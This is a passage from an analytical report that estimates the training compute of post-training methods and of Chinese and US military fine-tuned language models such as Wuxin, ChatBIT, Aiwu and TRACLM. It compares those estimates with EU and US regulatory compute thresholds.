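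The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards cumulative compute unless the data is public, although Erben and colleagues recommended excluding compute for synthetic data that other developers could reuse. This compute is also hard for outsiders to see. A contractor that buys the text from a commercial model through an online interface doesn't run the chips that produced it, so its records don't show them.

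Reinforcement learning adds similar compute inside the training run, because the model writes several answers to each question, and a program or another model then scores them. Writing an answer takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and training on it takes 6, for a total of 8. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to write the answers, because the answers depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training a different model.

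Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model gets 10,000 questions and writes 16 answers to each, at 5,000 tokens an answer. That is 800 million tokens and 4.5×10^19 FLOP, about 11 times the fine-tuning example, even though the questions would fit in a few books. Compute here depends mainly on how many answers the model writes and how long they are, so the size of the dataset is a poor guide to it.

Scoring the model's outputs may add more compute. In *DeepTrans* (2025), researchers trained a translation model with reinforcement learning on 16 chips, eight of which only ran DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run such a judge, but not the compute used to train it.

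Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, since much of the time goes to generating answers token by token. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. On these estimates, applying the usual 40% to the chip-hours of such a run would overstate the FLOP by a factor of 2 to 40.

### When post-training stops being small

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, is the best-documented large case. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the following costs in H800 chip-hours:

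| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 |
| Total | 147,000 |

The whole R1 project took 147,000 chip-hours, adding about 5% to V3's roughly 2.8 million. Without R1-Zero, which is a separate model, it added less than 2%. The whole project's share of FLOP is probably smaller than its share of chip-hours. At 5% to 20% utilization, it used between 2.6×10^22 and 1.0×10^23 FLOP, or about 1% to 3% of V3's training compute. Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute, which now looks too high.

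Counting operations gives a compatible answer for R1-Zero, the largest item. Thinking Machines calculates that DeepSeek trained it on 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens in a smaller run of the same kind. If every R1-Zero answer had reached that cap, generating and training on them would have taken about 5×10^22 FLOP, or 14% of what the chips could do at peak. The true figure is presumably lower, because many answers would have been shorter.

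R1 falls below the Commission's one-third test because a third of V3's compute is 1.1×10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the top of the range for R1. But the fallback limit of 3.3×10^22 FLOP, for modifiers who can't estimate the original compute, lies inside that range.

In small projects, reinforcement learning already uses most of the compute. *Glasseek* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching repeatedly for information. Fine-tuning on examples took about 240 chip-hours, and reinforcement learning took about 1,536, for only 12,800 attempts at questions. *DeepTrans* used about one chip-hour for fine-tuning and 2,000 for reinforcement learning. If Glasseek's chips were H100s, the whole project took at most about 1.4×10^21 FLOP, a twenty-fourth of the fallback limit.

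The clearest evidence that post-training can use a lot of compute comes from Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor reports scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model, until post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Cursor also reports that 85% of the compute for a later model, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

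If the other 15% was used to train Kimi K2.5, the added compute was 5.7 times the original, or 17 times the Commission's one-third limit. These figures rest on a company's claims about its own product, which it gave only as proportions without defining what counts as compute. Still, a defence contractor could fine-tune an existing model in the same way.

If fine-tuning made up 85% of total compute on a base the size of V3, it would add about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold without counting the base. Even at 20% utilization, the top of Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning, that would take about 11,000 H100s for 100 days.

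### Trial runs that nobody releases

Most projects train a model several times and keep one result. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its openly documented models, describes fine-tuning with four learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Each run used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four together used about 37,000 chip-hours. If one of them produced the released model, that run used about 9,200.

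Final training runs can take a smaller share of compute across a whole company. Denain and Wu found that they accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The gap in FLOP is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. These companies also train models from scratch, and a team fine-tuning someone else's model has fewer choices to test.

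The final run's compute is the better figure to compare with a legal threshold, since the Commission doesn't count failed experiments. But an estimate based on a press report that a ministry rented a cluster for two months may be several times too high, because the rental covers everything the team did in that time, as well as idle hours.

### The chips behind each threshold

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the number of chips needed to reach a threshold. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, one H100 performs about 3.5×10^19 FLOP per day. The table uses 30 days for the lower figures and 100 days for the higher ones. The last column gives the number of chips needed at 50% and 15% utilization.

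| FLOP | What the figure marks | Chip-days | H100s needed at 40% | H100s at 50% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3×10^22 | EU fallback limit for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 960 | 32 for 30 days | 26 to 87 |
| 10^23 | EU sign that a model is general-purpose | 2,900 | 96 for 30 days | 78 to 260 |
| 3.3×10^24 | EU fallback limit for modifying a model with systemic risk | 96,000 | 960 for 100 days | 780 to 2,600 |
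| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 290,000 | 2,900 for 100 days | 2,300 to 7,800 |
| 10^26 | SB 53 and the revoked US order | 2.9 million | 29,000 for 100 days | 23,000 to 78,000 |

Llama 3.1 405B is a rough check on the upper rows. At 3.8×10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, the same assumptions give 67 days of training, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report as usual for a leading run. They also found that broken chips hardly affect the result. Failures about every three hours cut utilization in Meta's Llama 3 training by only about 1%.

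The chip type matters more. The A100, which the US Army team used, has about a third of the H100's rated speed, so every chip count in the table would be roughly three times higher with A100s. Reinforcement learning would also raise the counts. At 5% to 20% utilization, reaching 3.3×10^22 FLOP in a month would take 64 to about 260 H100s.

Thirty-two H100s fit in four standard servers. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, renting them for a month would cost $35,000 to $70,000, which almost any defence contractor could afford. At the same prices, 10^25 FLOP would cost $10 million to $21 million and 10^26 would cost $100 million to $210 million, up to three times Heim and Koessler's estimates.

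The supply of text limits the compute of ordinary fine-tuning more than money does. Using 3.3×10^22 FLOP on a 7-billion-parameter model means training it on about 790 billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times the Army's collection. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same compute still requires 79 billion tokens. A developer could train on a smaller collection thousands of times, but long before that the model would only be memorising the text. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because the model generates most of the text itself.

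The largest computing sites now far exceed the scale in the table. Cursor writes that it is training its next model with Colossus 2, a data centre with computing power equal to a million H100s. At 40% utilization, the full site would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. In practice it would take longer, because utilization tends to fall when a single job runs on that many chips.

### How wrong each method can be

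Counting operations is more reliable for an outsider who knows the number of parameters, tokens and passes. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing utilization. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from attention (a few per cent), LoRA (a factor of 1.5) and whatever the developers left out about synthetic data. If they didn't report the number of passes, the estimate for fine-tuning is usually uncertain by a further factor of two or three.

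The hardware method starts with a threefold uncertainty because Erben and colleagues give a normal utilization range of 20% to 60%. An unreported number format can add to this uncertainty. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and these two unknowns alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

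Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware method for regulators, partly because it works for any training technique. They note that the two methods typically agree within a factor of two, which is looser than the 30% accuracy the Commission expects of providers, who can work from their own records.

Epoch AI grades outside estimates by their margin of error, with each range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones by 10 and "speculative" ones by 31. An estimate based on utilization within the normal range can still be confident. One based on guesses about both the training time and the chips is usually speculative, and no better estimate is possible for a military model known only from a press release.

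Many comparisons with the thresholds hold even if the error is as large as the speculative grade, the widest, allows. If the central estimate for a run is 10^20 FLOP, an error of that size could raise it to 3×10^21, less than a tenth of the lowest EU limit of 3.3×10^22. It could carry a run past that limit only if the central estimate of added compute were above about 10^21 FLOP.

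## Chinese military papers: Wuxin, ChatBIT and Aiwu

Chinese military researchers have published enough about two fine-tuned models for outsiders to estimate the fine-tuning compute. Wuxin, a small model that answers questions about soldiers' training injuries, took a few times 10^16 FLOP. ChatBIT, a larger model for questions about military intelligence, probably took between 2×10^18 and 2×10^20 FLOP. Both runs would be under 3.3×10^22 FLOP, the lowest EU compute threshold for those who modify a model, even if these estimates were 31 times too low. Aiwu's developers report no training of its weights, so its added training compute appears to be zero.

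### Wuxin's eleven minutes of training

Wuxin is the best documented of these projects. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Wuxin*, report the base model, data, training settings, chip and running time, so both estimation methods work. They are from the North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan and the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary police force. Their subject is the prevention and treatment of fractures, torn muscles and similar injuries that soldiers suffer in training.

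The team started from cMedQA2, a public Chinese collection of 108,000 medical questions and about 204,000 answers. They used an international disease classification and a military medical handbook to select a little over 2,000 question-and-answer pairs. They added more than 500 pairs from published research, and experts checked the results.

The base model was Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that can already follow instructions. The team trained it on the pairs for 10 passes, cutting off each example at 512 tokens. If all 2,500 examples had reached that length, the run would have processed 12.8 million tokens and used 3.8×10^16 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

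Most examples were probably shorter. In the collection that supplied most of the pairs, the team counted an average of 48 words per question and 101 per answer. At one token per word, that gives about 1.1×10^16 FLOP. The pairs the team chose may be longer than average, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

The paper misprints the model's parameter count as 0.5亿, or 50 million. The "0.5B" in the model's name means half a billion, and the paper explains that B stands for billion. Using the misprinted figure would make the estimate ten times too small and imply that the chip ran at less than 5% of its rated speed, which is unlikely for a run like this.

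The team used a single Nvidia A10 chip with 24 gigabytes of memory and a 16-bit number format, in which Nvidia rates the A10 at 125 trillion FLOP/s. The run that scored best took 11.39 minutes, so it used at most 8.5×10^16 FLOP, the total at full rated speed. At the normal utilization of 20% to 60%, it used between 1.7×10^16 and 5.1×10^16 FLOP.

The ranges from the two methods overlap between 1.7×10^16 and 3.8×10^16 FLOP. One method uses the amount of text and the other uses elapsed time, and they share only the model and the run, so their agreement is good evidence that the estimate is about right. The same A10 would have to run at its full rated speed for more than eight years to reach 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

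Wuxin's training compute would have stayed far below regulatory thresholds even with a larger base model or more data. The system supports versions of Qwen2 with up to 72 billion parameters. Training the largest version on the same examples would have taken at most 5.5×10^18 FLOP, although the model would not have fitted on one A10. Training the small model on ten passes over all the answers in cMedQA2 would have taken about 9×10^17 FLOP.

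The cumulative compute depends almost entirely on how many tokens Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2-0.5B. If it used 36 trillion, the estimate for the later Qwen3-8B, pretraining took about 1.1×10^23 FLOP. That is close to the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model but only about a hundredth of 10^25. Reaching 10^25 FLOP with a model this small would have required more than 3 quadrillion training tokens.

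### What Wuxin's scores measure

Zhu and colleagues compared LoRA with another memory-saving method, GaLore, which trains all the original weights but stores the corrections to them in compressed form. In both methods, the rank controls how much detail the added or compressed matrices can hold. The FLOP figures below assume that the A10 ran at its full rated speed, so they are upper limits.

| Method | Minutes | FLOP at most | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
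|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaLore, rank 128 | 11.09 | 8.3×10^16 | 12.98 | 24.63 |
| GaLore, rank 512 | 11.39 | 8.5×10^16 | 30.58 | 39.61 |
| GaLore, rank 1,024 | 11.72 | 8.8×10^16 | 29.59 | 38.77 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 17.66 | 1.3×10^17 | 3.09 | 13.48 |

BLEU and ROUGE compare a model's answer with a reference answer that the developers treat as correct. BLEU-4 counts how many runs of up to four words in the model's answer also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. Both scores go up to 100.

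LoRA normally needs less arithmetic than training all the weights, so its longer running time here is probably due to the high rank. By Thinking Machines' count for a square matrix, LoRA does more arithmetic than full fine-tuning once the rank exceeds a sixth of the matrix's width. Qwen2-0.5B is 896 numbers wide, so at rank 1,024 the added matrices were larger than many of the matrices they accompanied. For a square matrix of that width, this LoRA run did about three times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. The Wuxin result is therefore not evidence that LoRA is generally slower.

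It is also not good evidence that LoRA learns less. Zhu and colleagues list a single learning rate, do not report separate tuning for LoRA, and acknowledge that their LoRA setup needs further adjustment.

The scores also don't show how much the training helped, because the results table has no row for the unmodified Qwen2-0.5B. They measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer, not whether it is medically correct, so a correct answer in different words could score lower than one that recommends the wrong treatment in similar words.

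The team's claim that Wuxin reduces invented answers rests mainly on three example questions. For "Who are you?", a version trained conventionally, with all the weights updated and no compression, produced advice on neck pain, massage and acupuncture. The team suggests that this version had memorised its training data. The GaLore version's output correctly identified the model as Alibaba's Qwen. On questions about muscle strains and fractures, the team judged the GaLore answers more professional and practical than LoRA's.

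The four runs in the table took 52 minutes altogether and used at most 3.9×10^17 FLOP. The conventional run would add a little more, but the team does not report its length. The total for all these experiments would still be below 10^18 FLOP.

### ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues

ChatBIT is better known, but its developers disclosed less about its training. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. Two of the six authors work at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The others are at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

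ChatBIT's developers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Their abstract does not include token counts, the number of training passes or the hardware used. Reuters, whose report made ChatBIT widely known, could not confirm its computing power (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*).

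Any estimate therefore has to assume a dialogue length and a number of passes over the data. Each token takes 7.8×10^10 FLOP, six times the number of parameters. The table shows a low, a middle and a high case. The high case uses dialogues of 2,048 tokens, the most LLaMA-13B can process at once. The last column assumes Nvidia A100 chips at 40% utilization.

| Tokens per dialogue | Passes | Added compute (FLOP) | A100 chip-hours |
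|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.6×10^18 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.3×10^19 | 52 |
| 2,048 | 10 | 1.6×10^20 | 360 |

In the middle case, one server with eight A100s would finish in under seven hours. In the high case, it would take about two days.

The high and low cases differ by a factor of 100, but both are far below the EU limit. That limit, a third of LLaMA-13B's training compute, is about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, or 160 times the high case. If the team used LoRA at an ordinary rank, both figures would fall by up to a third. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), by an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites the ChatBIT paper in a passage on LoRA, which suggests that the team used it.

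Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogue records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She is right about the scale. At 1,000 tokens each, the records contain 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the text that Meta used to train LLaMA-13B.

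ChatBIT keeps what LLaMA-13B learned from its original training text, so the size of the fine-tuning dataset limits how much the model could learn about military matters, but not how capable it is overall. Meta, which had an interest in playing down the case, called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant" given what it said China was spending on AI (Reuters story in the Taipei Times, 2024).

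### A check against Vicuna-13B

Vicuna-13B is a useful comparison because its developers started from the same base model and published their training cost. American university researchers released the chatbot in March 2023 after fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The Vicuna Team (2023) put the training cost at around $300. The dataset contained about 70,000 conversations, according to a secondary account, BestHub's *How Vicuna-13B Achieves ChatGPT‑Level Performance with Low‑Cost Open‑Source Training*.

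The documentation of SkyPilot, the software the researchers used to rent the machines, gives the same cost. According to the documentation, the machines were spot instances, which are spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount and can take back at short notice.

At an assumed price of $1.50 per A100-hour, $300 would have bought 200 chip-hours. That is 9×10^19 FLOP at 40% utilization, or 3.4×10^19 at 15%, a plausible utilization for a small team.

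The lower figure matches the amount of training text, since three passes over 70,000 conversations, each at the maximum of 2,048 tokens, would take 3.4×10^19 FLOP. The higher figure would require about eight passes, or conversations so long that the researchers had to split them into several pieces. Both are possible, but the lower figure, which implies low utilization, needs fewer assumptions.

The same training on 100,000 dialogues instead of 70,000 would have taken between 5×10^19 and 1.3×10^20 FLOP. That is within the range for ChatBIT, but two to six times the middle case. The middle case is therefore too low if ChatBIT's dialogues resembled conversations with ChatGPT, which often run to many turns, and more realistic if most were a single question and answer. The abstract does not make clear which they were, so 10^20 FLOP is a safer figure for avoiding an underestimate.

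Vicuna's cost also gives a rough upper limit on ChatBIT's compute. If Vicuna's developers paid only $1 per chip-hour and every A100 ran at its full rated speed, $300 would have bought 3.4×10^20 FLOP. Scaled to the size of ChatBIT's dataset, that is 4.8×10^20 FLOP, still almost 70 times below 3.3×10^22.

### Which Llama model ChatBIT used

News reports differ on ChatBIT's base model. In the version of the Reuters story in South Africa's Daily Maverick, Pomfret and Pang call it "Llama 2 13B" and say Meta released it in February 2023. The Taipei Times printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B". OODA Loop's summary of the same story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "an earlier Llama 13B". In July 2025, a commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still named Llama-2-13b.

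The dates suggest that the base model was the first LLaMA. Meta released it in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July, according to the comparison of possible base models in *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Cheung's account contains the same contradiction as the Reuters story. He describes the base as a 13-billion-parameter model "based on Llama 2", but the details he gives are those of the first LLaMA, including a training set of one trillion tokens and a paper Meta's researchers published in early 2023.

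Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B in both the Chinese and English versions of their abstract. Their description should count for more than the press reports because they chose and trained the model. The abstract is not conclusive, since some authors use "LLaMA" loosely for the whole model family, but the press reports offer no stronger evidence.

The choice of base model matters because Meta trained Llama 2 on about twice as much text as the first LLaMA. At 13 billion parameters, one trillion tokens gives 7.8×10^22 FLOP for the first LLaMA, and two trillion gives 1.6×10^23 for Llama 2. The EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP, lies between them. ChatBIT's base model is therefore above the threshold if the press reports are right and below it if the abstract is right.

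This makes little practical difference. The first LLaMA is only 22% below the mark, which is within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a provider's own estimate. The mark is only an indication, and a model's abilities can override it. ChatBIT's added compute is far less than a third of either model's total. The EU threshold of 10^25 is between 60 and 130 times the cumulative compute, and 10^26 is more than 600 times it.

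### The claim that ChatBIT reaches 90% of GPT-4

Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that ChatBIT performs at around 90% of the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, but that figure comes from the release of Vicuna-13B, and even there it was not a comparison with GPT-4. If the report were correct, a military team would have come close to one of the best models of its time with perhaps 10^20 FLOP of extra training.

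The Vicuna Team claimed that its model achieved more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, based on answers scored by GPT-4. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said that more rigorous testing was needed.

Two mistakes then changed the claim. Cheung treated GPT-4, the judge, as the standard of comparison, describing Vicuna-13B as having allegedly reached roughly 90% of its performance. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4", but Tom's Hardware applied the percentage to ChatBIT itself.

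Zhang and colleagues make a much smaller claim for ChatBIT, which scored higher than Vicuna-13B on military questions by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points on three versions of ROUGE. Both metrics measure wording shared with reference answers and have the same weaknesses as Wuxin's scores. ChatBIT should have had an advantage because it was trained on 100,000 military dialogues, whereas Vicuna-13B was trained on general conversations.

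Cheung describes two examples from the ChatBIT paper. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna-13B gave an incorrect answer. When they asked about measures of how much a weapon contributes to combat power, ChatBIT gave a detailed explanation and Vicuna-13B a superficial one. The researchers take such results as a sign that the model is ready for use in military question answering and analysis. But they chose the examples themselves, and neither compares ChatBIT with a model stronger than Vicuna-13B. Reuters found no statement in the paper about whether the model had entered service.

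### Aiwu's prompts and knowledge base

Aiwu came from the same People's Armed Police university as Wuxin and shares two of its authors. It is a command-support system built around GLM-6B, an open Chinese model with about 6 billion parameters. Commanders talk to a virtual staff officer that helps them interpret orders and draft plans. Cheung cites it as an example of the PLA's interest in lightweight models for places with little computing power.

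Cui and colleagues tested Aiwu on an earthquake rescue. The system transcribes the commander's speech, then GLM-6B picks out the key elements, such as the task, the people and the place, and a person confirms them. The system then calls smaller, specialised models to find nearby rescue units and plan routes. It combines the results with information from a military knowledge base to write a movement plan.

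The knowledge base works without any change to the model. Software splits documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, it finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and adds them to the prompt. GLM-6B can then use facts that were not in its training data.

Cui and colleagues use the term "prompt engineering training", which could be mistaken for a training run, to mean giving the model instructions, background and examples in its prompt. Their system design also lists pretraining and instruction fine-tuning among the ways to give a model military skills. But they report no training data or settings, and they call the earthquake case a zero-shot test, meaning that the model received no worked examples of the task. They present a second round of pretraining and optimisation based on human preferences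 as next steps.

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, wrote about the system again several months later. This review, by members of the same group, lists five ways in which they had tuned Aiwu:

- adding speech recognition and speech output;
- prompting with a command knowledge base;
- connecting the smaller models;
- feeding in precise data;
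- using commanders' feedback in later prompts.

None of them requires a change to GLM-6B's weights. The authors place Aiwu at the stage of concept development and pilot use.

On the published evidence, Aiwu therefore added no training compute. Its cumulative compute is that of GLM-6B, which its developers trained on about a trillion tokens of Chinese and English, according to Cui and colleagues. For a model with 6 billion parameters, that is about 3.6×10^22 FLOP, less than half of the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Running the model also takes compute, about 2.4×10^13 FLOP for a 2,000-token prompt, but this is not training compute.

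The hardware limits how much compute any unreported training could have used. The team had two Nvidia V100S cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Cui and colleagues list each card's speed as 7 trillion FLOP/s, but that is for double precision, a more exact number format than developers usually use to train language models. Nvidia rates the card at about 130 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so using the 7 trillion figure in the hardware method would make the estimate almost 20 times too low. At the 16-bit rate, both cards running at full speed for a month would perform 6.7×10^20 FLOP, about a fiftieth of 3.3×10^22.

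Memory was probably a bigger obstacle to training than arithmetic. Training GLM-6B on a single pass over 80 million tokens, about the amount the US Army collected for TRACLM, would take 2.9×10^18 FLOP, or about eight hours on the two cards at 40% utilization. But ordinary fine-tuning of all 6 billion parameters needs more than the 64 gigabytes of memory the cards have between them. This may be partly why Wuxin's developers later paid so much attention to GaLore, which reduces memory use but requires about the same amount of arithmetic.

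The team chose a small local model partly for security, since military networks are closed and can't use online services. It also found that asking online models military questions directly could trigger blocking errors. The team tested LLaMA-7B locally, but noted that its Chinese was weak and regarded Meta's models as outside Chinese control.

### Llama in jamming and battle simulation

Two other Chinese defence companies have published work with Llama 2, but neither case comes with training figures. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used it in an air combat simulation in which an aircraft tries to jam enemy radar. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the general jamming settings, while separate agents that learned by trial and error made moment-to-moment adjustments. Adding the language model raised the agents' reward scores by about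 25% to 31%.

It is unclear from the press description what the AVIC researchers trained. Pomfret and Pang quote the paper as using Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies". The strategies belong to the agents, so this wording would fit a Llama model that only received prompts. But Cheung cites the same paper when he describes direct preference optimisation, which changes a language model's weights by showing it pairs of better and worse answers. He also captions a diagram from the paper as showing how the researchers trained and debugged Llama 2. The researchers probably did fine-tune it, but the training compute cannot be calculated without the number of examples or the size of the model.

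Researchers at the China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), a state arms maker, considered using Llama 2 to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers train against. The model would interpret the battlefield and propose actions for the units. Cheung presents the work as exploratory. He reproduces a diagram of a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version and, citing the paper, describes fine-tuning with human feedback. This suggests that NORINCO planned to train the model but does not show that it carried out the training.

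With ChatBIT's numbers, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model for three passes over 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 1.3×10^20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning could raise that several times over, but the base model would still account for nearly all of the cumulative compute. Training it on two trillion tokens would take 8.4×10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about a twelfth of 10^25.

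### Tianji and the move to newer base models

Chinese companies also sell military models. A review by Gao and colleagues describes Tianji, a defence model from Yuanting Technology. The company says little about how it made Tianji, but reportedly adapted existing models with instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using material such as military terms, regulations and exercise records. The review names ChatGLM, LLaMA and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, among the models built into Tianji, but gives no token counts, hardware or training time. It lists the model as released but reports no use of it.

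Gao and colleagues see a shortage of good military text as one of the main obstacles to better models. Much of the material is secret, units hold it on separate networks and in different formats, and people without military training find it hard to label. Gao and colleagues suggest synthetic text as one remedy. If other groups face the same shortage, their fine-tuning runs will probably stay small even when they have plenty of chips. Wuxin fits this pattern, as its team found only about 2,500 pairs that it considered good enough.

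The review also sets out three stages of training on military text: a second round of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation. Wuxin, which members of the group helped publish in 2025, includes only supervised fine-tuning. As a next step, the Wuxin paper instead proposes connecting the model to a structured database of facts.

Newer base models would change the totals more than any of these plans. According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely used both proprietary and open-source generative models to build intelligence tools, including models from foreign companies. A tool can use a model without fine-tuning it, as Aiwu shows.

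If ChatBIT's developers repeated their work with DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the middle estimate for the extra training would roughly triple, from 2.3×10^19 to 6.7×10^19 FLOP. Cumulative compute would rise more than 40-fold, from 7.8×10^22 to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or about a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. The extra training would use less than one ten-thousandth of the one-third limit for DeepSeek-V3.

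## US research models: TRACLM and EdgeRunner 20B

The published US military fine-tunes used somewhat more compute than Wuxin and about as much as ChatBIT. The US Army's TRACLM models took about 1.5×10^18 to 5×10^19 FLOP of added training, depending on the version. EdgeRunner 20B, which a private company made from an OpenAI model, probably took about 10^20 FLOP and at most 1.4×10^21. The lowest EU limit for modifiers, 3.3×10^22 FLOP, is 23 times that maximum. Both developers tested their own models, and the tests give little evidence of how much capability the training added.

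### Four versions of TRACLM

The Research and Analysis Center, part of Army Futures Command, trained the first three versions of TRACLM on computers at the Naval Postgraduate School. Ruiz and Sell report the chips and hours used for all three. The token counts and settings in the table come partly from the model cards that the center published for *traclm-v1-3b-base*, *traclm-v2-7b-base*, *traclm-v2-7b-instruct* and *traclm-v3-7b-instruct*.

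| Version | Base model | Training data | Passes | Chips and hours | FLOP from the text | FLOP from the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RedPajama-INCITE 3B | 90 million tokens of Army publications | 1 | 16 V100s, 18 hours | 1.5×10^18 | 2.6×10^19 to 7.8×10^19 |
| 2, first stage | Llama-2-7B | 90 million tokens of Army publications | 5 | 8 A40s, 4.5 hours | 1.8×10^19 | 3.9×10^18 to 1.2×10^19 |
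| 2, second stage | The first-stage model | 52,000 general questions and answers | 5 | 8 A40s, 3.5 hours | 3×10^18 | 3.0×10^18 to 9.1×10^18 |
| 3 | Mistral-7B | 800,000 questions and answers | 3 | 4 A100s, 26 hours | At most 2.2×10^19 | 2.3×10^19 to 7.0×10^19 |
| 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Not stated | 3 | 8 chips, hours not stated | At most 5×10^19 | Unknown |

The last two columns are estimates. The chip figures assume that each chip ran at 20% to 60% of Nvidia's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is 125 trillion FLOP/s for the V100, 150 trillion for the A40 and 312 trillion for the A100. The estimate for the second stage of version 2 also relies on a guess of 300 tokens for the length of a question and answer.

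For version 1, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 17. If the estimate based on text is right, the V100s ran at just over 1% of their rated speed. That is slow but plausible, because each chip handled one example at a time, and Ruiz and Sell had not yet adopted the software that packs short texts together and spreads the work efficiently across chips. The estimate based on text is better because the one based on hours includes time the chips spent waiting.

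For version 2, by contrast, the published figures imply more computation than the hardware could have done. Five passes over 90 million tokens would take 1.8×10^19 FLOP, and eight A40s running at peak speed for 4.5 hours can do only 1.9×10^19. The run also recomputed intermediate results to save memory, which raises the total to about 2.4×10^19 FLOP. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong or incomplete. Ruiz and Sell's count of 82.5 million tokens for the cleaned text isn't low enough to resolve the discrepancy. At 40% utilization, the chips would have completed only one or two passes. The published text size and number of passes give about 2×10^19 FLOP for both stages, which is probably too high.

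The model card for TRACLM version 3 gives no token total, but it lists about 2,550 updates per pass over the training data, each on 16 sequences. Each sequence could hold at most 4,096 tokens, so a pass covered no more than 167 million tokens and three passes no more than 500 million. Training 7.24 billion parameters on that many tokens would take at most 2.2×10^19 FLOP, or 19% of what the four A100s could have done in 26 hours. This nearly matches the hardware-based estimate at the low end of the normal utilization range.

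### From manuals to questions

TRACLM's training compute rose more than tenfold between versions 1 and 2, mostly because the model more than doubled in size and training passes increased from one to five. The Army text barely changed. For version 1, Ruiz and Sell only converted it to lowercase and tidied the spacing. For version 2, they also removed tables of contents, references and acknowledgements. They added a second training stage so that the model would answer questions.

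Version 2 struggled with follow-up questions. Ruiz and Sell suspected that its question-and-answer dataset was too small and contained nothing about the Army. For version 3 they used a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, to turn the Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, which they mixed with 300,000 general ones. They trained in a single stage, skipping the pass over raw text.

Mixtral wrote questions in several categories, such as summarising a passage or using Army vocabulary correctly. It then graded each question and answer using a second prompt, and the software retried up to ten times if the grade was too low.

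This probably took more compute than the training did. Suppose each attempt processed a total of 3,000 tokens, including the source passage, instructions, a worked example and grading. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model with about 13 billion active parameters, so 500,000 successful first attempts would take 3.9×10^19 FLOP, nearly twice the upper estimate for training.

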